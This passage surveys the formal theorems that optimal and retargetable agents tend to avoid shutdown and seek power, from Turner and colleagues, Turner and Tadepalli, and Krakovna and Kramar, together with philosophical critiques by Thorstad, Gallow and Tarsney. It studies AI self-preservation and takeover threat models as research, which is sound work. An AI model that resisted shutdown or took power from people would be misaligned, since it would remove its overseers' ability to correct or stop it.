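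If two states have reward 1, the orbit has 28 members. At γ = 0.9, right is optimal and left is not for 10 of them, left is optimal and right is not for 8, and the other 10 favour neither. So "most" can mean a narrow majority or even a tie, which is much weaker than the "almost every" in Saklakov's conclusion about confrontation. The count also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it, and the main objections to predicting behaviour from the count arise from this.

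### The swapping argument

In every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. The proof matches each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right.

The matching uses an involution, a permutation that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the others unchanged. A set X of visit distributions contains a copy of a set Y if some involution φ turns every member of Y into a member of X. In the running example, let φ swap A with B, A₁ with B₁, and A₂ with B₂. Everything the agent can do after going left then becomes something it can do after going right. The reverse is false, because staying in B₂ would become staying in A₂, which is impossible.

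Let left(R) and right(R) be the best values the agent can get under reward function R by going left and by going right. Suppose left(R) > right(R), and let φR be R with its rewards swapped in the same way.

1. The best plan on the left has a copy on the right, and under φR this copy earns what the original earned under R. So right(φR) ≥ left(R).
2. Any plan on the left earns under φR what its copy on the right earns under R. So left(φR) ≤ right(R).

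Putting these together gives

left(φR) ≤ right(R) < left(R) ≤ right(φR)

so φR favours right. Since φ turns different reward functions into different reward functions, no two that favour left share a partner. The orbit therefore has at least as many members that favour right as members that favour left. The reward in OFF does not change under φ, so going to OFF is exactly as attractive after the swap as before.

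For example, if R gives a reward of 1 in A₁ and A₂ and 0 elsewhere, left is better. Under φR, the rewards of 1 are in B₁ and B₂, so right is better. Some reward functions that favour right are not paired with one that favours left. For instance, a function that gives a reward of 1 in A₂ and B₂ favours right because the agent can stay in B₂, and swapping its rewards leaves the function unchanged.

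Turner and colleagues prove two general results in this way, and both hold for every discount factor from 0 to 1.

**Proposition 6.6** compares the POWER of two states. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′), then

POWER𝒟(s, γ) ≥most POWER𝒟(s′, γ)

If s also has a non-dominated option that is not part of the copy, the reverse inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The proposition ranks B₁ above A₁ and both above OFF, but it compares only two states at a time. The reward functions for which OFF has less POWER than A₁ need not be the ones for which A₁ has less than B₁, so the proposition does not establish that most reward functions give the whole ranking.

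Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s, when the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′.

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then for most distributions a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′.
- If the agent in s can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions, or an action with the same effect, then P𝒟(s, a, γ) ≥most P𝒟(s, a′, γ).

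The same proposition can support reassuring conclusions. In the paper's example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it, the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it leaves the robot with fewer options.

### Results for average reward

Proposition 6.9 is hard to apply to shutdown, because a copy must match the original step by step. In the running example, an agent that chooses OFF reaches its permanent state after one step. An agent that goes right must first spend a step in B, where it cannot stay. No involution can map the OFF path onto a path available on the right, so the proposition does not apply, even though going right offers more options.

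The difficulty disappears if the agent maximises average reward, because brief detours have no effect on a long-run average. For this case the paper replaces visit distributions with recurrent state distributions (RSDs). An RSD records the share of its time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. Formally, it is the limit of (1 − γ)f as γ approaches 1, where f is a visit distribution. From the start of the running example there are six:

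- all the time in A₁, B₁, B₂ or OFF
- half the time each in A₁ and A₂
- half the time each in B₁ and B₂, which is dominated as before

Proposition 6.12 is the counterpart of Proposition 6.6. If the RSDs available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated RSDs available from s′, then POWER𝒟(s, 1) ≥most POWER𝒟(s′, 1).

**Theorem 6.13** is the paper's main result. Let X and Y be two sets of RSDs available from s, and let P𝒟(X, average) be the probability that some policy that maximises average reward ends up in X. Suppose that X contains a copy of Y, and that the RSDs in X and Y have no states in common with any other non-dominated RSD. Then

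P𝒟(X, average) ≥most P𝒟(Y, average)

If X also contains a non-dominated RSD that is not part of the copy, the reverse inequality fails. The proof again works by swapping rewards between X and Y. The condition about shared states ensures that the swap leaves the agent's other long-run options unchanged.

The theorem applies most easily to environments with a repeated structure. For instance, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its RSDs divide into three similar groups, one for each room. The groups for any two rooms together contain a copy of the group for the third, so average-optimal policies tend to end up in one of those two rooms rather than the third.

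**Corollary 6.14** applies the theorem to a single state. Suppose that the agent can settle permanently in state x and also in some other state. Then

P𝒟(all RSDs except staying in x, average) ≥most P𝒟(staying in x, average)

If there is a third state where the agent can settle, the reverse inequality fails.

The corollary covers any state in which the agent can stay, such as a spot in the middle of a room where a robot could idle. For an ordinary spot, it implies only that average-optimal robots tend not to remain there forever, though they may still pass through. But an agent that enters a terminal state never leaves, so if average-optimal policies tend not to end up in OFF, they must tend not to enter it. Turner and colleagues conclude that such policies tend to avoid shutdown whenever a terminal state represents it and the agent has other places to settle.

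The results differ in the discount factors they cover:

| Result | What it compares | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9 | POWER and optimality of two actions | every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.12 | POWER of two states | γ = 1 only |
| Theorem 6.13 | where average-optimal policies end up | average reward only |
| Corollary 6.14 | settling in one state or anywhere else | average reward only |

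POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so for γ close enough to 1. The paper does not connect the results on optimality under average reward to discount factors just below 1, and leaves this for future work.

### Counting the lasting states

Corollary 6.14 guarantees only that shutdown does not win a majority. In simple cases one can calculate the exact fraction. Suppose that an agent maximising average reward can settle in any one of k + 1 states, one of which is shutdown, and that it has no other non-dominated long-run options. Its best policy is to go to whichever of these states has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so

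probability that shutdown is optimal = 1/(k + 1)

The probability that shutdown has the highest reward among the k + 1 states is 25 per cent for k = 3 and 1 per cent for k = 99. The rewards need not be independent. In the orbit of any reward function whose rewards are all different, shutdown has the highest reward among these states in exactly 1/(k + 1) of the permutations.

A discounting agent also cares about what happens on the way. Suppose that it can enter shutdown in one step, or go to a junction for one step and then settle in any of the k other states. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown pays x per step. Continuing is worth (1 − γ)c + γm on the same scale, where c is the reward at the junction and m is the highest of the k lasting rewards. The average of c is 1/2 and the average of m is k/(k + 1). Since x is uniform, the chance that it is higher than the value of continuing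 is 1 minus the average of that value:

1 − (1 − γ)/2 − γk/(k + 1)

| Discount factor | Shutdown optimal, k = 3 | Shutdown optimal, k = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| average reward | 25% | 1% |

An agent with γ = 0.5 gives half its weight to the junction, where it has no choice, so 96 additional places to settle make only a modest difference. At γ = 0.99, the figures are close to those for average reward. Far-sightedness increased what the robot stood to lose in the off-switch calculation, and here it gives more weight to the part of the future where the agent has many states to choose from.

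Turner and colleagues expected more complex environments to produce stronger incentives but did not prove it. They asked, for instance, whether the tendency is stronger in an environment where Theorem 6.13 holds for a million involutions than in one where it holds for only one. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), partly settled the matter with lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, under which a greater proportion of goals lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

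### The Pac-Man example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. They keep the rules for how the player and ghosts move, but discard the game's score and allow any reward function over the game's states. When the player dies, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final position of everything on the screen.

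In the position they consider, a ghost is immediately to the player's left. Going left leads only to one terminal state, while going in other directions lets the player reach thousands of RSDs. Corollary 6.14 therefore implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left. If all of these RSDs were single states with independent and identically distributed rewards, going left would be optimal for less than one reward function in a thousand. Almost none of these reward functions resemble the real score, so the tendency to avoid the ghost comes from the rules of the game rather than from any reward for surviving.

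The conclusion applies only to dying at that moment. A "game over" screen with the pieces in different positions is a different state, so the thousands of alternatives include ways of dying later in the game. A policy that avoids the ghost now in order to die in a particular corner of the maze still counts as avoiding shutdown. If the modeller merged all the "game over" screens into one state, the corollary would apply to death in general. But the agent could then reach that state by many routes, and the choice between left and right would no longer be a choice between dying and never dying.

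### The limits of the theorems

Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might start to seek power on a large scale. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". This is partly because the theorems assume finitely many states and an agent that always knows which state it is in, while most real tasks are only partially observable.

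The symmetry conditions are also strict. A copy has to be exact, so the theorems may not apply if two parts of an environment differ only slightly in one transition probability. Such irregularities are common. The paper leaves "almost similar" sets of options to future work, although it would be surprising if a tiny change in one probability removed a large majority. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the tendency may still exist when they fail.

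Theorem 6.13 and its corollary describe where average-optimal policies end up, not which actions they take to get there. These are nearly the same question when a terminal state is one step away. For more distant goals the answers can differ, and seeking POWER can then be a detour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two states. From the first it can reach three lasting outcomes, and from the second only two of those three. With uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4 in the first state and 2/3 in the second. Yet moving to the first state is optimal with probability only 1/3, and moving to the second with probability 2/3.

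This is possible because POWER averages how much the agent can obtain, while optimality probability measures how often an action is best. The additional outcome is the best of the three for a third of reward functions. For the rest, the agent can also reach the best outcome through the state with less POWER, and that route is better. So it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER, and in some environments it is false. The two measures agree at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think forks are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions, such as permanent shutdown.

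The restriction to optimal policies matters too, because an optimal policy can exploit options that no real agent would find. Somebody buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning number, but few people would call this the power to win the lottery. The paper gives the example of an environment with 10 to the power of 10 billion actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to one outcome, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. POWER tends to be higher in the second state, which has three outcomes. An agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly discover only one of them, so in practice it would have more control in the first state.

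To handle such cases, the paper defines a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Suppose the agent starts one step before these two states, rewards are uniform and γ = 1. If the agent acts at random, its POWER is 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it has learned how to reach the three easy outcomes, and would be 5/6 with full knowledge of all five. An agent can therefore gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the theory to partially observable environments and to many non-optimal ways of making decisions.

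The theorems don't address what happens to other agents. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people as needing a further argument.

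## What counting reward functions does and does not show

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal policies in finite MDPs, so a forecast about real machines needs several further premises. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. If an agent can either enter permanent shutdown or settle elsewhere, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to avoid shutdown, at least when it maximises average reward.
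2. The states used in the count are the right ones for describing real agents and their goals.
3. The goals of advanced agents will resemble a random draw from the reward functions counted.
4. Advanced agents will act almost optimally for the goals they have.
5. Avoiding shutdown and keeping options open usually involve taking power away from people.
6. Advanced agents will want that power enough to accept the costs and risks of taking it.

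Therefore, advanced agents will probably seek power over people.

Turner and colleagues do not make this whole argument, and they only conjecture a link between seeking POWER and disempowering others. They note that AI designers "usually try to specify a good reward function", but add that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage bad power-seeking.

Premises 3 and 4 are largely about how training works. The others are conceptual, and three philosophers who have examined them do not reject premise 1. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts the theorems but disputes what people infer from them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from different assumptions and reaches a similar result about keeping options open. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also uses permutations to define what holds for most goals, and defends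 a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most of them.

### How many states make up shutdown

A count of reward functions depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad shows this by modifying the running example, in which the agent can go left, go right or go to OFF. The modified version replaces OFF with Dreamland, a network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it over going left, and most favour entering it over going right.

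Dreamland needs only three states if the agent can also stay in any of them, because every route on the right then has a copy in Dreamland. With uniform rewards and an agent that maximises average reward, OFF was optimal with probability 23.5 per cent. A three-state Dreamland is optimal with probability 48.6 per cent, more than either left or right. With four states, the probability is 56 per cent, more than left and right combined.

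The formula 1/(k + 1) for a single shutdown state extends to m shutdown states. If the agent can settle in any of these or in any of k states outside shutdown, and the rewards are again independent draws from one continuous distribution, the probability that the best policy enters shutdown is m/(m + k).

| States inside shutdown (m) | 3 states outside | 99 states outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% |
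| 3 | 50% | 2.9% |
| 99 | 97.1% | 50% |
| 9,900 | 99.97% | 99% |

A modeller can produce the same effect without inventing a Dreamland or changing the robot's physical situation, by including a record of past actions in each state. In the formal model, the coffee robot keeps picking actions even in OFF. If it has two actions per step and ten steps left, it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different records after entering OFF and another 1,024 after staying ON. If each complete record gets its own random reward, OFF is optimal exactly half the time.

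Thorstad presents Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then teaching agents that Dreamland exists would easily remedy the danger. Thorstad argues that a threat with such a simple fix is not much of an existential risk.

A defender can reply that the remedy is harder to carry out than it sounds. The agent could do so much outside Dreamland that most reward functions would favour Dreamland only if it had an enormous number of states that the agent values differently. Dreamland would also have to run on hardware that people could unplug, so an agent that likes Dreamland would have a reason to protect the hardware. An agent that stayed in Dreamland would also be useless to its owner, so designers would look for reward functions that keep it working. We can't infer how agents with those reward functions would behave from the fact that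 most reward functions favour Dreamland.

The other option is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer. If all m states share a single reward, the probability that shutdown is optimal falls back to 1/(k + 1). But the same correction applies outside Dreamland. If the agent sees only three kinds of outcome among the 99 states outside, and values the states of each kind equally, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/4 rather than 1/100. So the count requires first knowing which differences the agent cares about.

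I think a defender should accept this and argue for a particular way of counting. People mostly build machines to get results in the outside world, such as coffee or working software. These goals distinguish many outside states but ignore the sheep and the record of idle actions, so shutdown does behave like a single state. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about goals that is not part of the theorem, and the size of the majority depends on how finely those goals distinguish outcomes.

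In Thorstad's version of the theorem, shutdown ranks last at every discount factor below 1, but Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result only for average reward. The theorems do support entering Dreamland at every discount factor, because it contains exact copies of the other routes.

### From keeping options to taking power

Premises 5 and 6 concern what agents would do to people. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

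- **Goal Realization:** some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of them, but Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare, so might not rob a bank even if there were no risk of getting caught. Gallow similarly argues that becoming a billionaire would be useful but may not be worth the time and the risk of failure. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*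 that even Goal Realization requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

The theorems are stronger than the informal thesis on this point. A reward function covers everything the agent values, including its scruples and the downsides of its actions, and an optimal policy takes all of this into account. So when avoiding shutdown is optimal, it is the best thing to do overall and not just useful. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that such theorems establish Goal Pursuit for avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. The dispute is about whether they establish anything about power over people.

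Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting. The argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the theorems most naturally support a different claim, that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist shutdown. This claim matters as a reply to people who say they would simply switch such an agent off, but it assumes the agent already has dangerous goals.

One could try to close the gap by arguing that an agent keeps its options open by taking as many resources as it can, so that it can do more and people can do less to stop it. Thorstad replies that getting rid of people may also remove options, and that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake. One could also argue that the theorems are already about power, but POWER measures how well an agent can achieve a range of goals, and an agent could use that ability to save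 whales or help people.

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment": machines might hold illegitimate power over people, people might lose the means to build a flourishing life, or people might lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Thorstad argues that POWER-seeking implies none of these. An agent can even count as seeking POWER when it shuts itself down, if its reward function assigns the highest reward to shutdown.

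Premise 5 has some support when people hold the off switch. An agent that disables the switch takes away one power that people had over it, whatever it does next. That loss of control is real but much smaller than the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate this difference in degree by comparing AI systems with nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

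Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proposed a model in 2015 that deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent can move resources between them. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of the region where people live is worth at most c to the agent. If the agent could gain more than c elsewhere by using that region's resources, every optimal policy extracts some of them. So an agent that cares a little about people may still take resources they need. Thorstad answers that the model does not specify how much weight the agent gives to the human region. If designers make the weight large, the same reasoning implies that the agent would move resources into that region. The model also does not establish that the agent would take enough to disempower anyone permanently.

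### What random desires make likely

Gallow tests the thesis by granting that an agent's desires are random and asking which choices then become likely. The model starts from a list of possible worlds, each a complete account of how things might turn out. A desire function assigns a number to each world, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Gallow calls desires "sampled randomly" if three conditions hold:

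- No world has a higher expected number than any other.
- For each world, the number is as likely to exceed this expected value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning the number for one world tells us nothing about the numbers for the others.

Under these conditions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer action A to action B as B to A, however useful A may look. If the descriptions of the worlds also include the action taken, each of n available actions is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. In a single choice among three actions, one of which is shutdown, the agent therefore chooses shutdown at least 25 per cent of the time.

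With three or more actions, some can still be likelier than others. Gallow finds three biases.

The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose that one action leads to one world for certain, while each of two others leads to four worlds with equal probability. If the numbers for all worlds come from the same normal distribution, the certain action is best about 40 per cent of the time and the others about 30 per cent each, because averaging over four worlds brings an action's expected value closer to the middle of the distribution. The certain action is also the most likely to be worst.

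The agent also has a bias towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them so that it will choose a. If the values of the three reachable worlds are independent draws from one distribution, keeping its desires is best two times out of three, because that option leads to two of the three worlds.

The last bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, the agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. There are ten prizes, say, and an agent that reaches the last one must take it. The first prize is then the best with probability 10 per cent, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 90 per cent. The earlier result that shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(k + 1) follows from the same arithmetic.

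Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play first than to take the safe option. It is also unclear whether these biases favour eliminating people. A plan to do so may leave much to chance because it depends on how people respond, and a world without other agents may present fewer choices. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

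One objection is that even if any two plans are equally likely to be best, one class of plans may be more likely than another to contain the best plan. If 900 of an agent's 1,000 plans begin by improving its technology, and each plan is equally likely to be best, there is a 90 per cent chance that the best plan begins that way. When a reader raised a similar objection online, Gallow replied that such cases involve two opposing biases. Plans that start by gaining power may be more numerous, but they may also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which effect would be stronger.

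The assumption that worlds have independent values is more questionable, because most recognisable goals treat similar outcomes similarly. Suppose one machine can move a quantity up or down by 1, while a better machine can move it up or down by 3. If the four outcomes have independent random values, the agent prefers the better machine only half the time. If the agent simply wants more of the quantity, or less of it, it always prefers the better machine. Assuming independence removes much of what makes resources and technology useful, which is partly why Gallow doesn't find a bias towards them.

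Clark avoids distributions over goals altogether, but concedes to Gallow that the argument about human override identifies an incentive without predicting behaviour.

### Ranking situations by power

Tarsney examines what is true in the claim that power is useful for most goals, without assuming discounted rewards or independent values. In the model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

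Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Permuting a function's utilities among the outcomes does not change its probability, the distribution does not rule out any region of utility functions, and the agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent always chooses it with probability 1. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

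Tarsney then compares four ways to define "more power":

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | strict |
| Interiority | X extends the range of lotteries beyond Y's in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries after some relabelling of outcomes, and others | weak only |
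| Permuted interiority | X extends beyond Y's relabelled lotteries in every direction | strict |

Tarsney uses inclusion to defend the claim about survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, and a surviving agent could perhaps get the same lottery by doing nothing. This works only if the outcomes do not include whether the agent survived. If they do, surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from being destroyed, and inclusion no longer applies. Survival might still rank higher, but only under the relations that allow relabelling, so Tarsney's result also depends on how the modeller describes the world.

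The theorems also imply that an agent may take risks to gain power. If its present situation is worth 0.8, a more powerful one 0.9, and failure 0, the agent will try for the more powerful one when the chance of failure is below 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Interiority guarantees that the gain is positive, but does not determine how large it is.

A more basic limitation is that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents choose. Tarsney proves this with two situations, illustrated here with four outcomes. In X, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

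| Agent's utilities | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses X because it wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please chooses Y because it wants the power to bring about the best. The three conditions are consistent with either kind being more common, so to predict the choice, we need to know something about where the agents' goals come from.

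This difficulty matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could be in a better position, and near-absolute power is almost as good. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, an agent whose present prospects are worth 0.2 would accept up to an 80 per cent chance of failure to get absolute power, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 would accept at most 5 per cent. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful cannot hope for absolute power and seeking power is often risky.

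Tarsney's definitions also leave open whether gaining power means taking it from others. In one example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Tarsney thinks that power must become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but has no theorem about when disempowering others is itself useful for most goals.

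## From optimal policies to trained systems

Two papers have tried to extend Turner and colleagues' theorems to trained systems. One drops the assumption that agents act optimally, and the other counts only the goals that fit what the agent did in training.

### Decision rules that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the optimal policy with any decision rule that has an adjustable input, such as a reward function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, for example dying now and surviving. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every input that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. It is n-retargetable if there are n permutations for which:

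- each one turns any input that favours A into an input that favours B
- the new inputs are still ones that the rule accepts
- two different permutations never lead to the same new input, even from different starting points.

They prove that, for an n-retargetable rule, every orbit contains at least n times as many inputs that favour B as inputs that favour A. The proof extends the earlier swapping argument. Each input that favours A now has n partners that favour B, and no two inputs share a partner.

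Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a game of Pac-Man that has three possible endings: the ghost kills the player now, or the player survives to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. An optimal player chooses death in two of the six and survival in four. A Boltzmann-rational player, which makes mistakes, chooses each ending with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the ending's utility and T is a "temperature". Higher temperatures make the choice more random.

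| Utility of death | Assignments | Chance of death, T = 1 | Chance of death, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.3% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7% | 32.6% |
| 0 | 2 | under 0.01% | 25.4% |

At T = 1, the player is more likely to survive than to die in four of the six assignments, just like the optimal player. At T = 20, it is more likely to survive in all six, although it chooses much less well, because two of the three endings involve survival and a player that chooses at random survives two times out of three. The theorem also covers a player that always picks the ending with the lowest utility. For all these players, the chance of death averaged over the six assignments is exactly one third.

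The tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side, not from optimality or competence, so it is as sensitive as before to how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. It also depends on whether the modeller permutes actions or final outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions. If every action except climbing down a ladder is fatal, a rule that picks the first action with the highest immediate reward is 4-retargetable away from climbing down, so for most reward functions it kills the player. A rule that picks the best final outcome tends to keep the player alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and less useful to anyone building an AI system.

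The theorem can apply to training if the input is the reward function and the decision rule is the whole process of training a policy and running it. Whether it applies then depends on what the learning algorithm can discover. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to the rewards could retarget it towards the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli compare it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. The agent can collect a key in the first room, and can also collect a sword if it leaves. An agent that stays because the key is worth more will leave if somebody swaps the two rewards.

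They speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable, because a good algorithm is largely one that can train agents for many different tasks. On this view, the agents of 2022 were safe only because they could not learn anything as complicated as staying switched on against their designers' wishes. The theorem doesn't predict which reward functions designers will choose, and it is still a conjecture that swapping rewards would swap behaviour in large training runs.

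### Goals that fit the training

A count over all reward functions includes many goals that training rules out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals consistent with training. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is optimal in every visited state.

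In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. This training was fully consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new state where one action leads to permanent shutdown. They make six assumptions:

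- Training gives the agent a goal, which a reward function can represent.
- Every goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

Training does not constrain the rewards in unvisited states, so swapping two of them turns one compatible goal into another. Let x be a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and let V be the discounted number of visits it can make there, counting a visit at the next step as 1. Shutdown gives its reward only once. Leaving ties aside, the argument has two steps:

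1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward is at least V times the reward in x. When γ is high enough, V is greater than 1, so shutdown has the higher reward of the two.
2. After a swap, x has this higher reward and the agent can collect it V times, while shutdown gives the lower reward once. Shutdown is no longer optimal.

If there are n states like x, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that do not, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown.

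Two of the assumptions do more work than this formula suggests. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent can go straight to any of three states and stay there, so that V is 10. The formula guarantees that at least 75 per cent of goals avoid shutdown. With independent uniform rewards, the exact figures are:

| Range of rewards | Shutdown gives its reward | Goals that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | at every step | 25% |
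| 0 to 1 | once | 0.025% |
| −1 to 0 | once | 86% |

If shutdown gives a reward only once, that reward has to be more than ten times as large as the best alternative's, which almost never happens. If every reward is negative, the result reverses, as it did for the agents that Martin and colleagues studied.

Clark points out that the result is analytic rather than experimental, and that it replaces one idealisation with another. Krakovna and Kramar no longer assume that the agent is optimal for a goal somebody chose, but they do assume that its goal is drawn at random from those that training left open. They would like future work to relax this assumption, among others.

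### Values an agent could easily have acquired

Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that a trained system's values in unvisited states are drawn at random. Trained systems learn general features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases, so their values in unvisited states depend on what they learned in visited ones. For example, somebody who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, stealing the snake would be as likely a goal as walking away, because no albino snake appeared in training.

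In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad makes a similar objection to the original orbits, calling permutations of an agent's values "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so its behaviour does not depend on what it would do if they were rearranged. The permutations could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them, but Thorstad doubts this. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives values that favour robbery, but it does not follow that Thorstad was lucky to avoid having them.

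If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. Thorstad's upbringing hasn't changed, but the share has risen from 50 to 75 per cent because there are more crimes to choose from.

This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability. The CoinRun agent fits Thorstad's account better than a random draw. If its values in unvisited states had been random, it would have done something arbitrary when the coin moved. But it ran competently to the end of the level, so it had learned a general feature and applied it to the new case. It was the wrong feature, and nothing in the training could have revealed this.

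To predict whether a system will avoid shutdown, we need to know which features it learns and how they generalise. Most training rewards finishing tasks. An agent that has learned to value finished tasks has a reason to avoid shutdown in a new situation, whatever share of the reward permutations favour avoiding it. If its training also rewarded obeying requests to stop, that behaviour may generalise too. Thorstad accepts that current training may contain too few such requests and that adding more could improve safety, but notes that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does not address this.

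### Reward as a training signal

Both theorems use a reward function to represent what an agent wants. Turner (2022), in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the reward used in training is a poor guide to what the trained agent wants. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these may not involve any goal of getting reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is recognising rubbish and moving its arm when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens those habits. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, because training has never reinforced thoughts about the button.

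Some learning algorithms have been proven to converge to the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner also argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that seek it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things. And if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects as strongly for an interest in red objects as for an interest in reward.

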